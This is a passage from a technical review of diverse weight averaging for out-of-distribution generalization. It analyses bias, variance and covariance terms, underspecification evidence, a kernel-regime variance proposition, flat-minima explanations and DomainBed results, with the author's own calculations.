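The result on the reversed domain is almost inevitable. In the two training domains combined, colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape matches it 75% of the time. When the two indicate different labels, colour is right with probability 0.85·0.25/(0.85·0.25 + 0.15·0.75) = 0.65, so the best possible classifier for the training data always follows colour. Well-trained members will all score about 10% and make the same mistakes, so averaging them can correct almost none of those mistakes. Other methods do no better under the same selection rule. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced the DomainBed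 benchmark, reports scores on the reversed domain of 10.0% for ordinary training and 10.1% for IRM, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues designed for this problem.

The lower mean for the weight average comes entirely from the other two domains. When either of those is held out, the training colours match the labels only about half the time, so the networks must rely on shape. With the 90% domain held out, the weight average scores 2.4 points less than the single model, while the ensemble scores only 0.5 less. Bias can't explain the gap between the ensemble and the weight average, because they have the same bias up to the locality term. This experiment uses small convolutional networks without pretraining, unlike DiWA's main experiments, so the networks' weights may be too far apart to average well, in which case some of the apparent failure under correlation shift is due to poor locality.

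The labels are also noisy, but the theory assumes noiseless labels. Removing the noise would spoil the test, because it would also remove the correlation shift as Ramé and colleagues define it. Adapting the theory is easier, by letting f_S and f_T be the probability of label 1 given the image. The expected error then gains a term for the randomness of the test labels, and averaging doesn't affect that term.

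With this change, we can calculate the correlation shift from the dataset's definition. If shape and colour both point to label 1, that label has a probability of 0.944 in training and 0.250 in the reversed domain. If only the shape points to it, the probabilities are 0.346 and 0.964. Shape and colour agree in 30% of the reversed images, so the correlation shift term is

0.3·(0.250 − 0.944)² + 0.7·(0.964 − 0.346)² ≈ 0.41.

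Label noise adds 0.08. A perfect predictor for the training domains would thus have a squared error of 0.49 on the reversed domain, about twice the 0.25 that one would get by answering 0.5 every time. (Ramé and colleagues don't report this calculation.)

Model selection also matters. Ye and colleagues argue that validation data from the training domains may be unsuitable under correlation shift, because very high training accuracy often accompanies low test accuracy. Ramé and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, selecting models on test-domain data. The single model's accuracy on the reversed domain rose from 10.3% to 21.5%, and greedy weight averaging also reached 21.5%. IRM reached 58.5% and a later method with a similar aim, from *Fishr* (2021), 58.9%. The figures for the ensemble and the plain weight average did not change, presumably because both use all 20 runs.

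This second comparison is between a model chosen using test data and averages made without it. Lemma 3 only compares the average with a random member, so the theory doesn't predict the 11-point gap. The gap does show that some trained networks relied less on colour than others, and that plain averaging lost this advantage.

Ye and colleagues' other datasets would allow a better test. One is a modified version of CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, in which correlation shift also dominates. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on it, and locality would be less of a concern when averaging several networks fine-tuned this way.

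### Diversity shift raises bias too

Ramé and colleagues associate correlation shift with bias and diversity shift with variance. Their Proposition 2 does not fully match this pairing, because support mismatch counts as bias even though it is a change in the inputs.

Training data do not determine what a network should predict on a kind of input that never occurs in training. Different runs may give different answers, which is variance, but they may also extrapolate in the same wrong way, which is bias. If every elephant in the training photographs is grey and every run relies on that, the networks may all misclassify an elephant drawn in red ink. In the example above, the networks' average prediction on the unfamiliar inputs is off by 0.6, and adding more networks to the average would not change that. The amount of shift alone doesn't determine the size of the support mismatch term, which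 can be small if the networks happen to extrapolate correctly on average.

Weight averaging does well on datasets such as PACS, for which Ye and colleagues estimate a high diversity shift. Diversity shift is close to support mismatch, so their estimate suggests that much of the shift in PACS is support mismatch. Proposition 2 allows bias to be large in that case, and only measuring bias and variance can show whether variance is larger.

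Diversity shift can raise the bias even when no test input is new. Suppose that night photographs make up 1% of the training data, and that the average prediction is off by 0.5 on them and correct on everything else. The squared bias on the training domain is only 0.01·0.25 = 0.0025. On a test set with 90% night photographs it is 0.225, although no correct answer has changed. All of this is weighted in-distribution bias, the term that Proposition 2 drops. The small-bias assumption rules out such cases because it covers every possible training input, however rare. Good validation accuracy is weak evidence for it, since rare inputs hardly affect validation accuracy. (This example, too, is an addition to the published analysis.)

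### Can pretraining remove the mismatch?

Ramé and colleagues accept that support mismatch is irreducible for raw inputs, but suggest that pretraining can reduce it in feature space. They rely on *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022). Ruan and colleagues study an encoder that turns each input into a representation z, followed by a classifier trained on z, and ask when every classifier that is optimal on the training domain will also be optimal on the test domain.

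The proof assumes unlimited training data, that an input's correct label is the same in every domain, and that the same set of labels occurs in every domain. Two conditions are then necessary and sufficient: z must keep the information needed to predict the label in all domains, and the same values of z must occur in every domain. If a photograph and a drawing of an elephant have the same z, training a classifier on the photograph also trains it on the drawing's z.

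Both conditions matter. An encoder that gives every image the same z removes all support mismatch but is useless for classification. An encoder that places drawings of elephants among photographs of rhinos turns support mismatch into correlation shift, because a z seen in training now has a different correct label.

This works only if pretraining supplies some knowledge of the test domain. Ruan and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" result for encoders chosen without such knowledge. For every test domain outside the training support on which the encoder beats a constant encoder, there are many on which it does worse. On PACS, they trained an encoder either on all four domains or with the test domain left out. To approximate the worst classifier that still fits the training domain, they added wrongly labelled test images to the classifier's training data. The average log-likelihood (zero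 is perfect) on the test domain was −0.8 when the encoder was trained on that domain and −4.2 when it was not.

CLIP's pretraining may supply the necessary knowledge because its web images come in many styles, and a photograph and a drawing of the same thing often have similar captions. Ruan and colleagues compared a linear classifier on CLIP's features with ordinary fine-tuning of a network pretrained on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 architecture for both. The CLIP classifier was more accurate on PACS (90.3% against 86.7%) and OfficeHome (70.6% against 66.4%), but much less accurate on the wildlife photographs of TerraIncognita (29.6% against 53.0%), probably because CLIP's pretraining data contain few images from automatic wildlife cameras. These results fit the support explanation, but they don't show how much of the error is bias and how much is variance.

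The argument is weaker for DiWA's experiments on these datasets, because they start from a network pretrained on ImageNet rather than on captioned images. DiWA also fine-tunes the encoder on the training domains alone, so even if pretraining gave photographs and drawings similar features, fine-tuning could make those features less similar.

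## Variance: disagreement between training runs on unfamiliar inputs

Variance measures how much training runs disagree. If l and l′ are two independent learning procedures, then

var(x) = ½·E[(f(x, θ(l)) − f(x, θ(l′)))²],

so we can estimate it by training a network twice and comparing the predictions, without knowing the correct output. Two runs can agree on nearly all familiar inputs and still disagree on unfamiliar ones. Ramé and colleagues argue that variance grows under diversity shift, and that this is why weight averaging helps there. There is good evidence that it grows. Their proof is weaker than the evidence, and it is doubtful that variance is the larger part of the error.

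### How far runs part on shifted data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They contrast this with failures caused by a misleading cue in the training data. If the cue were the only cause, identically trained networks should all fail in the same way, which is bias in the decomposition. If they fail in different ways, the error includes variance.

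They trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, BiT, 30 times from one checkpoint, varying the seed and how they initialized the new last layer. The table gives mean accuracy in percent and the standard deviation between runs. The corrupted images are ImageNet photographs with one kind of damage at its highest intensity, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

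| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The spread on some corruptions is more than ten times the spread on ImageNet. A run's ImageNet accuracy also poorly predicted its accuracy on the corrupted images, since every confidence interval for the correlation included zero. Choosing the run with the best validation accuracy is therefore little better than choosing at random, so Lemma 3's comparison with a random member is more relevant than it first seemed. ObjectNet is a partial exception, with a rank correlation of 0.47 for BiT.

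In the best-known example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the added classifier and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on held-out MNLI data ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

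McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a dataset built to catch models that rely on shallow cues such as shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across runs. Accuracy was reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS, and nearly all the variation came from the sixth, in which the sentences share words but the first does not imply the second.

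Large differences like these could be a problem for weight averaging. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the BERT runs that did well on the sixth category and those that did badly lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

Medical images show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again from one pretrained network, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The runs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set (one-sided p = 0.007), although there were only 287 images from the new camera.

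### A spread in accuracy is not the variance

Most of these figures show how much accuracy varies between runs. The variance in Proposition 1 measures how much predictions on individual inputs vary between runs, and it can be large even if every run has the same accuracy.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The runs disagreed a great deal about two test images, which 36.2% and 60.7% of them classified correctly. If the errors on these images were independent, 21.97% of the runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. When errors on different images are close to independent, they average out over a large test set. Jordan estimated that the runs' accuracies on unlimited data from the same distribution had a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage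 points.

He also proved that the variance of a run's true error rate equals the average covariance between its errors on two randomly chosen inputs. So accuracy varies between runs only to the extent that runs that get one input wrong tend to get others wrong too. The BERT runs that relied on shared words are an extreme case.

The disagreement between pairs of runs is closer to what we want. D'Amour and colleagues report these rates:

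| | ImageNet | ImageNet, only classes also in ObjectNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.0% | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 6.4% | 9.4% | 25.3% |

On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 runs have almost identical accuracies, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, yet two of them give different answers on half the images. Similar accuracies therefore don't mean there is little variance to remove.

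Both measures rise under distribution shift. In 1,000 ImageNet training runs of a smaller network, Jordan estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy at 0.034 points on ImageNet, 0.071 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings. He says the reason for the increase is unknown.

### Proposition 3

Ramé and colleagues offer a reason in their Proposition 3, which expresses the variance in terms of the distance between the training and test inputs, under two assumptions.

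The first assumption is that the network is in the "kernel regime". When a network is very wide, its weights need to move only slightly during training, and over such small movements its output is nearly linear in the weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, show that in the limit of infinite width, the network trains exactly as its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights would. The behaviour of this linear model depends on the neural tangent kernel,

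K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

where the gradients are with respect to the weights at their initial values. K measures similarity as the network sees it. If K(x, x′) is large, a change in the weights that raises the output on x also raises it on x′.

Ramé and colleagues then treat the network as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. Suppose we learn the function's values at the training inputs X. The uncertainty that remains about its value at x is

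var(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X)·K(X, X)⁻¹·K(X, x).

Here K(X, X) is the table of similarities between training inputs, and K(x, X) lists the similarity between x and each training input. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is the part of that uncertainty that the training data remove.

With a single training input x1 and unit norms, so that K(x, x) = K(x1, x1) = 1, the formula reduces to 1 − K(x, x1)². If the similarity K(x, x1) between the test and training inputs is 0.9, the variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. At a similarity of 0.3, the variance is 0.91, almost as high as without any training.

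With many training inputs, the inverse matrix makes the formula hard to read. The second assumption removes this difficulty. It requires every training input to have the same norm, K(xS, xS) = λS, and any two different training inputs to be almost unrelated, with |K| no larger than a small ε. The matrix K(X, X) is then nearly λS times the identity, and

var(x) ≈ K(x, x) − (1/λS)·Σ K(x, xS)²,

where the sum runs over the training inputs. Each training input now removes its own share of the uncertainty. For example, two unrelated training inputs with a similarity of 0.6 to x leave a variance of 1 − 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.28. If the two were near-copies of each other, with a similarity of 0.9, the exact formula would give 0.62, because the second adds little to the first.

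The last step brings in the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two samples. Given some measure of similarity, MMD² is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. Ramé and colleagues use K² as the measure. For nS training inputs, they obtain

average variance = (nS/2λS)·MMD² + λT − (nS/2λS)·βT + O(ε),

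where λT is the average of K(x, x) over the test inputs and βT is the average of K² over pairs of different test inputs. For a given test set, then, variance is higher the further the training inputs are from it.

That comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes the training set. Experiments usually do the opposite, and then λT and βT change as well. Fortunately, βT also appears inside MMD², and the two occurrences cancel. What remains is

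average variance ≈ λT − (nS/λS)·(average of K² between test and training inputs),

which allows either set to change. As long as the test inputs have similar norms, the set that resembles the training data less has the higher variance.

### Problems with the premises

The assumption that training inputs are almost unrelated creates a problem that Ramé and colleagues don't discuss. A new image from the training distribution should resemble the training images about as little as they resemble each other. The variance of predictions on that image would then be close to λT, the highest value possible, even without a shift. Taken literally, the assumption means that variance can hardly increase when the data become unfamiliar.

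The paper also sketches a weaker version of the assumption, in which training inputs form groups of similar examples. Keeping one example from each group satisfies the original assumption, and a new image can now closely resemble the example kept from its group. Putting the other examples back can only lower the Gaussian-process variance, so the formula becomes an upper bound. This version is more realistic, but the variance itself may not rise with the shift even if the upper bound does.

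A more serious problem concerns what is random. The proof fixes both the training set and the network's initial weights, and attributes the variance to everything else in the learning procedure. But in the kernel regime, training on squared error until it converges leads to a single function,

f(x) = f_init(x) + K(x, X)·K(X, X)⁻¹·(y − f_init(X)),

where f_init is the network before training and y lists the training labels. Nothing on the right-hand side is random once the data and the initial weights are fixed. The order of the batches, for example, affects the route but not the destination. The variance between runs is therefore zero, whatever the Gaussian-process formula gives. (This objection and the calculations in the rest of this subsection are additions to the published analysis.)

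Jordan observed something close to this in practice. When he repeatedly trained a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of its accuracy was below 0.01%. The model's loss is convex, so it has a single best solution. Neural networks outside the kernel regime have many good solutions, and different runs can reach different ones.

Lee and colleagues do find that wide networks trained on squared error make predictions drawn from a Gaussian process. In the equation above, with the data fixed, such randomness can come only from f_init, so the initial weights must vary. Even then, the variance generally differs from the formula in the proof. Take one training input x1 with similarity k to x, and suppose that the untrained network's outputs on x and x1 have unit variance and correlation c. After training, the variance at x is

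1 − 2kc + k².

This equals 1 − k² only if c = k, meaning the correlation between the untrained outputs matches the kernel K. With k = 0.3 and c = 0.6, the true variance is 0.73, but 1 − k² gives 0.91.

Adding random initial weights to the proof wouldn't explain why DiWA's runs disagree, because they all start from the same weights. Their disagreement must come from things the proof leaves out, such as runs that stop before converging, hyperparameters that change the final solution, or departures from linearity.

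### What the formula does measure

The formula still has a useful meaning, which requires no Gaussian process. Suppose two sets of weights, θ1 and θ2, both fit the training data exactly, and the network is linear in its weights. They give the same output on every training input, so the difference θ1 − θ2 must be perpendicular to every training gradient. On a new input x their outputs differ by (θ1 − θ2)·∇f(x), and only the part of ∇f(x) that is perpendicular to the training gradients can contribute. The squared length of that part is exactly the formula's var(x). It follows that

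|f(x, θ1) − f(x, θ2)| ≤ √var(x) · ‖θ1 − θ2‖.

If the weights are 0.1 apart, the two networks can differ by at most 0.044 on the input with similarity 0.9, and by at most 0.095 on the input with similarity 0.3. The formula therefore gives the largest disagreement that the training data allow for a given distance between the weights. The actual disagreement depends on how far apart training moves the weights, and in which directions.

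This fits the idea of underspecification well. It also supports a suggestion by Ramé and colleagues that better pretraining could reduce the variance, because K depends on the initial weights. Pretraining that makes photographs and drawings similar could therefore reduce both variance and support mismatch. BiT's runs disagreed much less than the ResNet-50 runs on ObjectNet, but BiT is also a larger network, so pretraining may not be the only cause.

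### Does variance dominate under diversity shift?

Even if its premises held, Proposition 3 could not support Ramé and colleagues' claim that variance dominates under diversity shift. It concerns only how variance changes and doesn't compare variance with bias, which a mismatch in support can also increase.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured both bias and variance and reached the opposite conclusion. They split the CIFAR-10 training set at random into two halves of 25,000 images and trained a ResNet-34 on each half. The difference between the two networks' predictions estimates the variance, and subtracting this estimate from the total squared error gives the squared bias. They repeated this for three random splits and a range of network widths. They then tested the same networks on CIFAR10-C, which applies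 15 types of corruption to the test images. Both terms rose, but bias accounted for most of the increase in error.

Corruption changes the images but not their labels, so this is diversity shift as Ramé and colleagues define it. The two networks in each pair were also trained on different data, which makes variance easier to detect than changing only the seed would. However, Yang and colleagues trained small-image classifiers from scratch, whereas DiWA fine-tunes pretrained networks. Pretraining could shift the balance between bias and variance in either direction.

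The figures from D'Amour and colleagues allow a similar calculation for a fine-tuned network, though they don't make it themselves. Write each run's answer as a list with a 1 for the class it chose and a 0 for every other class, and do the same for the correct label. Half the squared distance between the answer and the label is 1 if the run is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its expected value is the error rate. The usual identity then splits the error rate into a bias part and a variance part. Two different answers are always the same distance apart, and working through the identity gives

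error rate = bias part + ½·(disagreement rate between two runs).

It follows that variance is the larger part exactly when two runs disagree more often than one run is wrong. Applied to the published figures, in percentage points:

| Network and test set | Error rate | Variance part | Bias part | Variance as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.1 | 8.0 | 16.1 | 33% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74.1 | 25.5 | 48.6 | 34% |
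| BiT, ImageNet | 13.8 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 23% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48.0 | 12.7 | 35.3 | 26% |

Variance roughly triples or quadruples under the shift, as Ramé and colleagues would expect. But bias starts higher and grows almost as fast, so it accounts for about two thirds of the increase in error for ResNet-50 and nearly three quarters for BiT. The comparison with ImageNet is somewhat rough because ObjectNet covers only some of ImageNet's classes, but this doesn't affect the split between bias and variance on ObjectNet itself.

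The table may understate variance because it uses only each network's chosen class and ignores its confidence. It also counts label errors and the peculiarities of the shared training set as bias. These objections apply less to Yang and colleagues, who used predicted probabilities and varied the data, and still found that bias dominated.

The balance also depends on the training procedure. Jordan proves that the disagreement rate equals the error rate if the runs are "class-wise calibrated", meaning, for example, that of the images that 30% of runs call a cat, 30% are cats. Variance would then be exactly half the error. Jordan also lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to about 87.5% in two ways. A large ensemble reached 91.2% when he removed data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and 89.8% when he removed 80% of the training data. Averaging can therefore improve equally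 accurate networks by different amounts.

DiWA's plain average of 20 runs had an error rate of 11.2% on PACS and 29.0% on OfficeHome, compared with 14.5% and 32.6% for the run with the best validation accuracy. If variance made up most of the error and the runs were nearly uncorrelated, we would expect larger reductions. The remaining error could be bias or variance that the runs have in common, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

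Weight averaging can be worthwhile even if the variance is smaller than the bias, because by Lemma 3 the improvement depends only on the difference between variance and covariance. With the training data and pretrained weights held fixed, the BiT runs are independent, so their covariance is zero. Averaging the predictions of many such runs would therefore remove nearly all of the variance on ObjectNet, which is about a quarter of the squared error.

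## Covariance: how much the averaged models must differ

How much averaging can remove depends on how closely the members' deviations agree. For a given input, write ρ = cov/var for the correlation between two members' deviations. The variance and covariance parts of Proposition 1 then add up to

var·(ρ + (1−ρ)/M).

The sum of the variance and covariance terms stays at var when the members' predictions are identical (ρ = 1) and falls as var/M when their deviations are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). For ρ between 0 and 1, it never drops below the covariance, ρ·var, however many members are averaged. At ρ = 0.5, for example, averaging any number of members reduces the sum no further than averaging two uncorrelated ones would.

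Ramé and colleagues conclude that members should be diverse, meaning that they should make different predictions. This advice is ambiguous. The gain in Lemma 3, ((M−1)/M)·(var − cov), grows if the covariance falls but also if the variance rises. Here is an invented example with five members and a squared bias of 0.10, ignoring the locality term:

| | Variance | Covariance | Error of one member | Error of the average | Gain |
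|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| Less covariance | 0.06 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.112 | 0.048 |
| More variance | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.180 | 0.132 | 0.048 |

Both changes make the members more diverse and increase the gain by the same amount, but one improves the average and the other worsens it.

Which case applies depends on where the members come from. Checkpoints from one run share their hyperparameters and batch order, so replacing them with separate runs should lower the covariance. But the covariance of separate runs is already zero if we treat the training data and pretrained weights as given, and making their hyperparameters more varied can then change only the variance and the bias. (The example and this distinction are additions to the published analysis.)

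### How experimenters measure diversity

Measuring the covariance directly would require the average prediction f̄(x), and therefore many runs. Ramé and colleagues use two substitutes.

The ratio-error of two members is the number of test inputs that only one of them gets wrong divided by the number that both get wrong. It depends heavily on accuracy. If two members err independently at a rate e, the ratio is 2(1−e)/e, which is 18 at an error rate of 10% and 3 at 40%, although the errors are uncorrelated in both cases. The ratio also mixes covariance with bias, because an input that every run gets wrong in the same way counts as a shared error. It does not account for which wrong class each member predicted, although averaging can sometimes correct two different mistakes.

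The other measure, CKAC (the complement of centered kernel alignment), compares features instead of predictions. Each network gets a table of the dot products between its last-layer inputs for every pair of test images, and CKAC is low if the two networks' tables are similar. This needs no labels, but it ignores the last layer, so two different classifiers on the same frozen encoder have a CKAC of zero even if they often disagree. CKAC can also be above zero for two networks that make the same predictions from different features.

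*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) measures diversity as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. Under squared error, this is the ambiguity in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity. It is exactly the ensemble's gain over its average member, so it can't separate the two cases in the table above either.

### Diversity and accuracy on OfficeHome

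Ramé and colleagues trained networks on OfficeHome's clip art, product pictures and photographs, and tested them on its art images. They averaged the weights of two to nine models, taken either from one run (with a checkpoint every 50 batches) or from different runs. The more diverse the models were, the more the weight average's accuracy exceeded their mean accuracy. The line fitted to this gain against diversity became steeper as the number of models, M, grew. With nine models, the gain rose by 0.297 per unit of diversity measured by ratio-error and by 0.179 per unit measured by CKAC. The researchers link the steepening to the covariance term's factor of (M−1)/M, which rises from 0.50 for two models to 0.89 for nine.

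This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some positive relation between gain and diversity is almost guaranteed if weight averages behave like ensembles. By the ambiguity identity, an ensemble's gain in squared error over its members equals the spread of their predictions. The experiment suggests that Lemma 1 holds well enough here and that accuracy roughly follows squared error, but it doesn't show that more diverse members produce a more accurate average.

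Another of their experiments compared the averages themselves. They took 60 sets of weights from one good run and 60 from separate runs, ranked each collection by validation accuracy, and averaged the best M. The two collections performed equally well at M = 1 and both improved as M grew, but the average of separate runs improved more. Lower covariance is the natural explanation, although the lower-ranked members of the two collections may also have differed in quality. Separate runs also required about sixty times as much training.

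Varying the training objective also helped. Averages of 60 runs scored 67.7% on the art images with ordinary training, 68.4% with Mixup (which trains on blends of images) and 68.2% with Coral (which makes features from different domains statistically similar). An average of runs from all three scored 69.1%. Ramé and colleagues found that runs with different objectives were more diverse, but as with ensembles of mixed depths, lower bias could explain part of the improvement.

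### The DomainBed results

The main test of DiWA was DomainBed, which holds out each domain of a dataset in turn. Ramé and colleagues used five of its datasets, and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They started the new last layer either from random weights or from "linear probing", which first trains that layer alone with the encoder frozen. Their average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Random last layer | Linear probing |
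|---|---|---|
| Single model with the best validation accuracy | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Weight average along one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Output ensemble of 20 runs | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Weight average of 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Weight average of 60 runs | 67.1 | 68.0 |

"Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" (2022) presented the 68.0 as a new record, 1.1 points above the 66.9 of SWAD, a method that averages weights along one run. But SWAD started from a random last layer, and when the 60-run average starts the same way, it leads by only 0.2 points. The table also shows that averaging along one run already achieves most of the improvement over a single model. Averaging 20 separate runs instead adds 0.2 to 0.5 points.

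The results for different numbers of runs allow a rough check of the formula, though Ramé and colleagues don't make one. With linear probing, averages of 5, 20 and 60 runs reached accuracies of 67.1, 67.6 and 68.0. If the error has the form a + b/M, where M is the number of runs, the gain from 5 to 20 runs implies that b is about 3.3 points. Going from 20 to 60 should then add about 0.1, but it added 0.4. The 60 runs used three different splits of the training data, while each average of 20 used only one. More varied data would lower the covariance, and therefore a, the error that remains however many runs are averaged. Ramé and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the larger M, but on this estimate the varied data mattered more. However, the differences are small, and the formula applies to squared error rather than accuracy.

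### Flat minima as a rival explanation

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) explains the success of weight averaging by the flatness of minima, without mentioning variance. A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. When the data change, the loss surface moves. Weights in the middle of a flat region probably still have a low loss, whereas weights at its edge may not.

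They make this precise with a robust loss, the highest training loss within a distance γ of the current weights:

L_γ(θ) = max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ γ of L(θ + Δ).

Their Theorem 1 states that, with high probability,

test loss < L_γ(θ) + ½·(divergence between training and test domains) + confidence term.

The divergence is twice the largest difference in any event's probability between the two domains, averaged over the training domains. The confidence term depends on γ and the amount of training data.

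SWAD averages the weights from every training step, beginning when the validation loss stops improving and ending when it has clearly risen. On PACS, Cha and colleagues measured how much the loss increased at random points around each solution. SWAD's solutions were flatter than those of ordinary training and of an older averaging method in every experiment. Plots of the loss showed ordinary solutions at the edge of a flat region and averaged solutions near its middle. Better accuracy on the training domains did not guarantee better accuracy on the held-out domain. CutMix, which pastes parts of images into each other, raised accuracy by 1.0 point on the training domains but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the held-out domain.

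The theorem itself gives little support to the claim that flat solutions generalise better. Ramé and colleagues object that flatness and distribution shift enter it as separate terms, so flatness should help equally with or without a shift. A more basic problem, which neither paper mentions, is that the bound can be too loose to distinguish between networks. If no test input can occur in training, the divergence is 2. The bound includes half of this, which is already the highest loss that the theorem allows, so it holds for any network. The confidence term is also far above that maximum of 1. For a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights and PACS's 10,000 images, it's about 50 even if the space of possible weights is only three times as wide as γ. Flat solutions may still generalise better, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

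The most relevant experiments use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to keep the highest loss in its neighbourhood low. Cha and colleagues combined it with SWAD:

| | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| Ordinary training + SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
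| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| SAM + SWAD | 87.1 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 65.5 |

SAM improves single models on average, but adding it to SWAD lowers mean accuracy from 66.9% to 65.5%. Cha and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the averaged weights less diverse. Ramé and colleagues later confirmed this on OfficeHome, where checkpoints from a SAM run had a lower ratio-error, a measure of diversity, than those from an ordinary run. SAM raised the accuracy of a single model from 62.9% to 63.5% but reduced that of their 20-run average from 67.3% to 66.7%. Adding SAM to an average of checkpoints from a single run made the solution even flatter but did not improve its accuracy on the art images.

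Two details make the drop from 66.9 to 65.5 look less decisive. SAM without SWAD had a hyperparameter search, while SAM with SWAD used default settings. Also, two thirds of the drop comes from TerraIncognita, where SAM harms single models too. Still, on all five datasets SWAD adds less to SAM than to ordinary training, as we would expect if SAM's checkpoints are less diverse.

But lower diversity can't be the whole explanation. The error of an average is bias² + cov + (var − cov)/M, so a fall in var − cov alone would reduce it. If SAM improves single models but makes their average worse, then bias² + cov must have risen. The ratio-error can't show which of the two rose.

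The two papers also disagree about how flat SAM's solutions are. Cha and colleagues found them less flat than SWAD's, while Ramé and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss and found them at least as flat as those of weight averaging. A defender of flat minima could therefore say that SAM finds the wrong kind of flatness.

Later evidence doesn't settle the dispute. *Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Few-Shot Domain Adaptation* (Xu, 2023), a master's thesis posted online in 2025, reports that combining weight averaging with SAM improves accuracy under distribution shift, which suggests that the two are compatible at least sometimes. But Xu proposed the combination mainly for adapting a model with a few labelled examples from the new domain, and neither SWAD nor DiWA uses such examples.

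### Distance from the centre

Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, offer a different geometric account. They fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, and treated the average of all 50 sets of weights as the centre. Each run ended at almost the same distance from it. Averages of more runs were closer to the centre and more accurate:

| Runs averaged | Distance from centre | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on shifted sets | Shifted accuracy predicted from 1/M |
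|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.13 | 79.72 | 46.37 | (fitted) |
| 2 | 9.19 | 80.24 | 47.76 | 47.64 |
| 3 | 7.44 | 80.35 | 48.18 | 48.06 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 80.47 | 48.53 | 48.39 |
| 50 | about 0 | 80.59 | 48.85 | (fitted) |

They then added random noise to the central weights, scaled to match the spread of the real runs. The resulting networks were about as accurate on ImageNet as trained networks at the same distance from the centre. Closeness to the centre therefore seems to matter more for accuracy than what the individual runs learned.

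This explanation makes the same predictions here as the variance account. The last column of the table, which is not from *Model Stock*, gives the accuracy predicted by a − b/M, with a and b fitted to the first and last rows. The predictions are within 0.14 points of the results in all the other rows. The two accounts agree because a network is roughly linear in its weights near the centre, so a deviation in the weights causes a proportional deviation in the output. Averaging M runs divides the distance from the centre by about √M, and the variance of the predictions by M. Jang and colleagues themselves describe the shrinking distance as a reduction in variance.

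The noise experiment is evidence against the idea that each run contributes useful knowledge of its own. When runs differ only in their seed, their deviations from the centre look like errors that averaging cancels, which is how the decomposition treats them. Runs with different data or objectives could still help by moving the centre itself.

Jang and colleagues use this geometry to get closer to the centre with only two fine-tuned models. For each layer, measure the weights from the pretrained values θ0. The changes made by any two runs have the same length r and meet at the same angle φ, so their dot product is r²·cos φ. The centre is the average of many such changes, so its dot product with either run, and hence with their midpoint, is also r²·cos φ. The midpoint's squared length is r²(1 + cos φ)/2. Dividing one by the other gives the point nearest the centre on the line from θ0 to the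 midpoint, which lies a fraction

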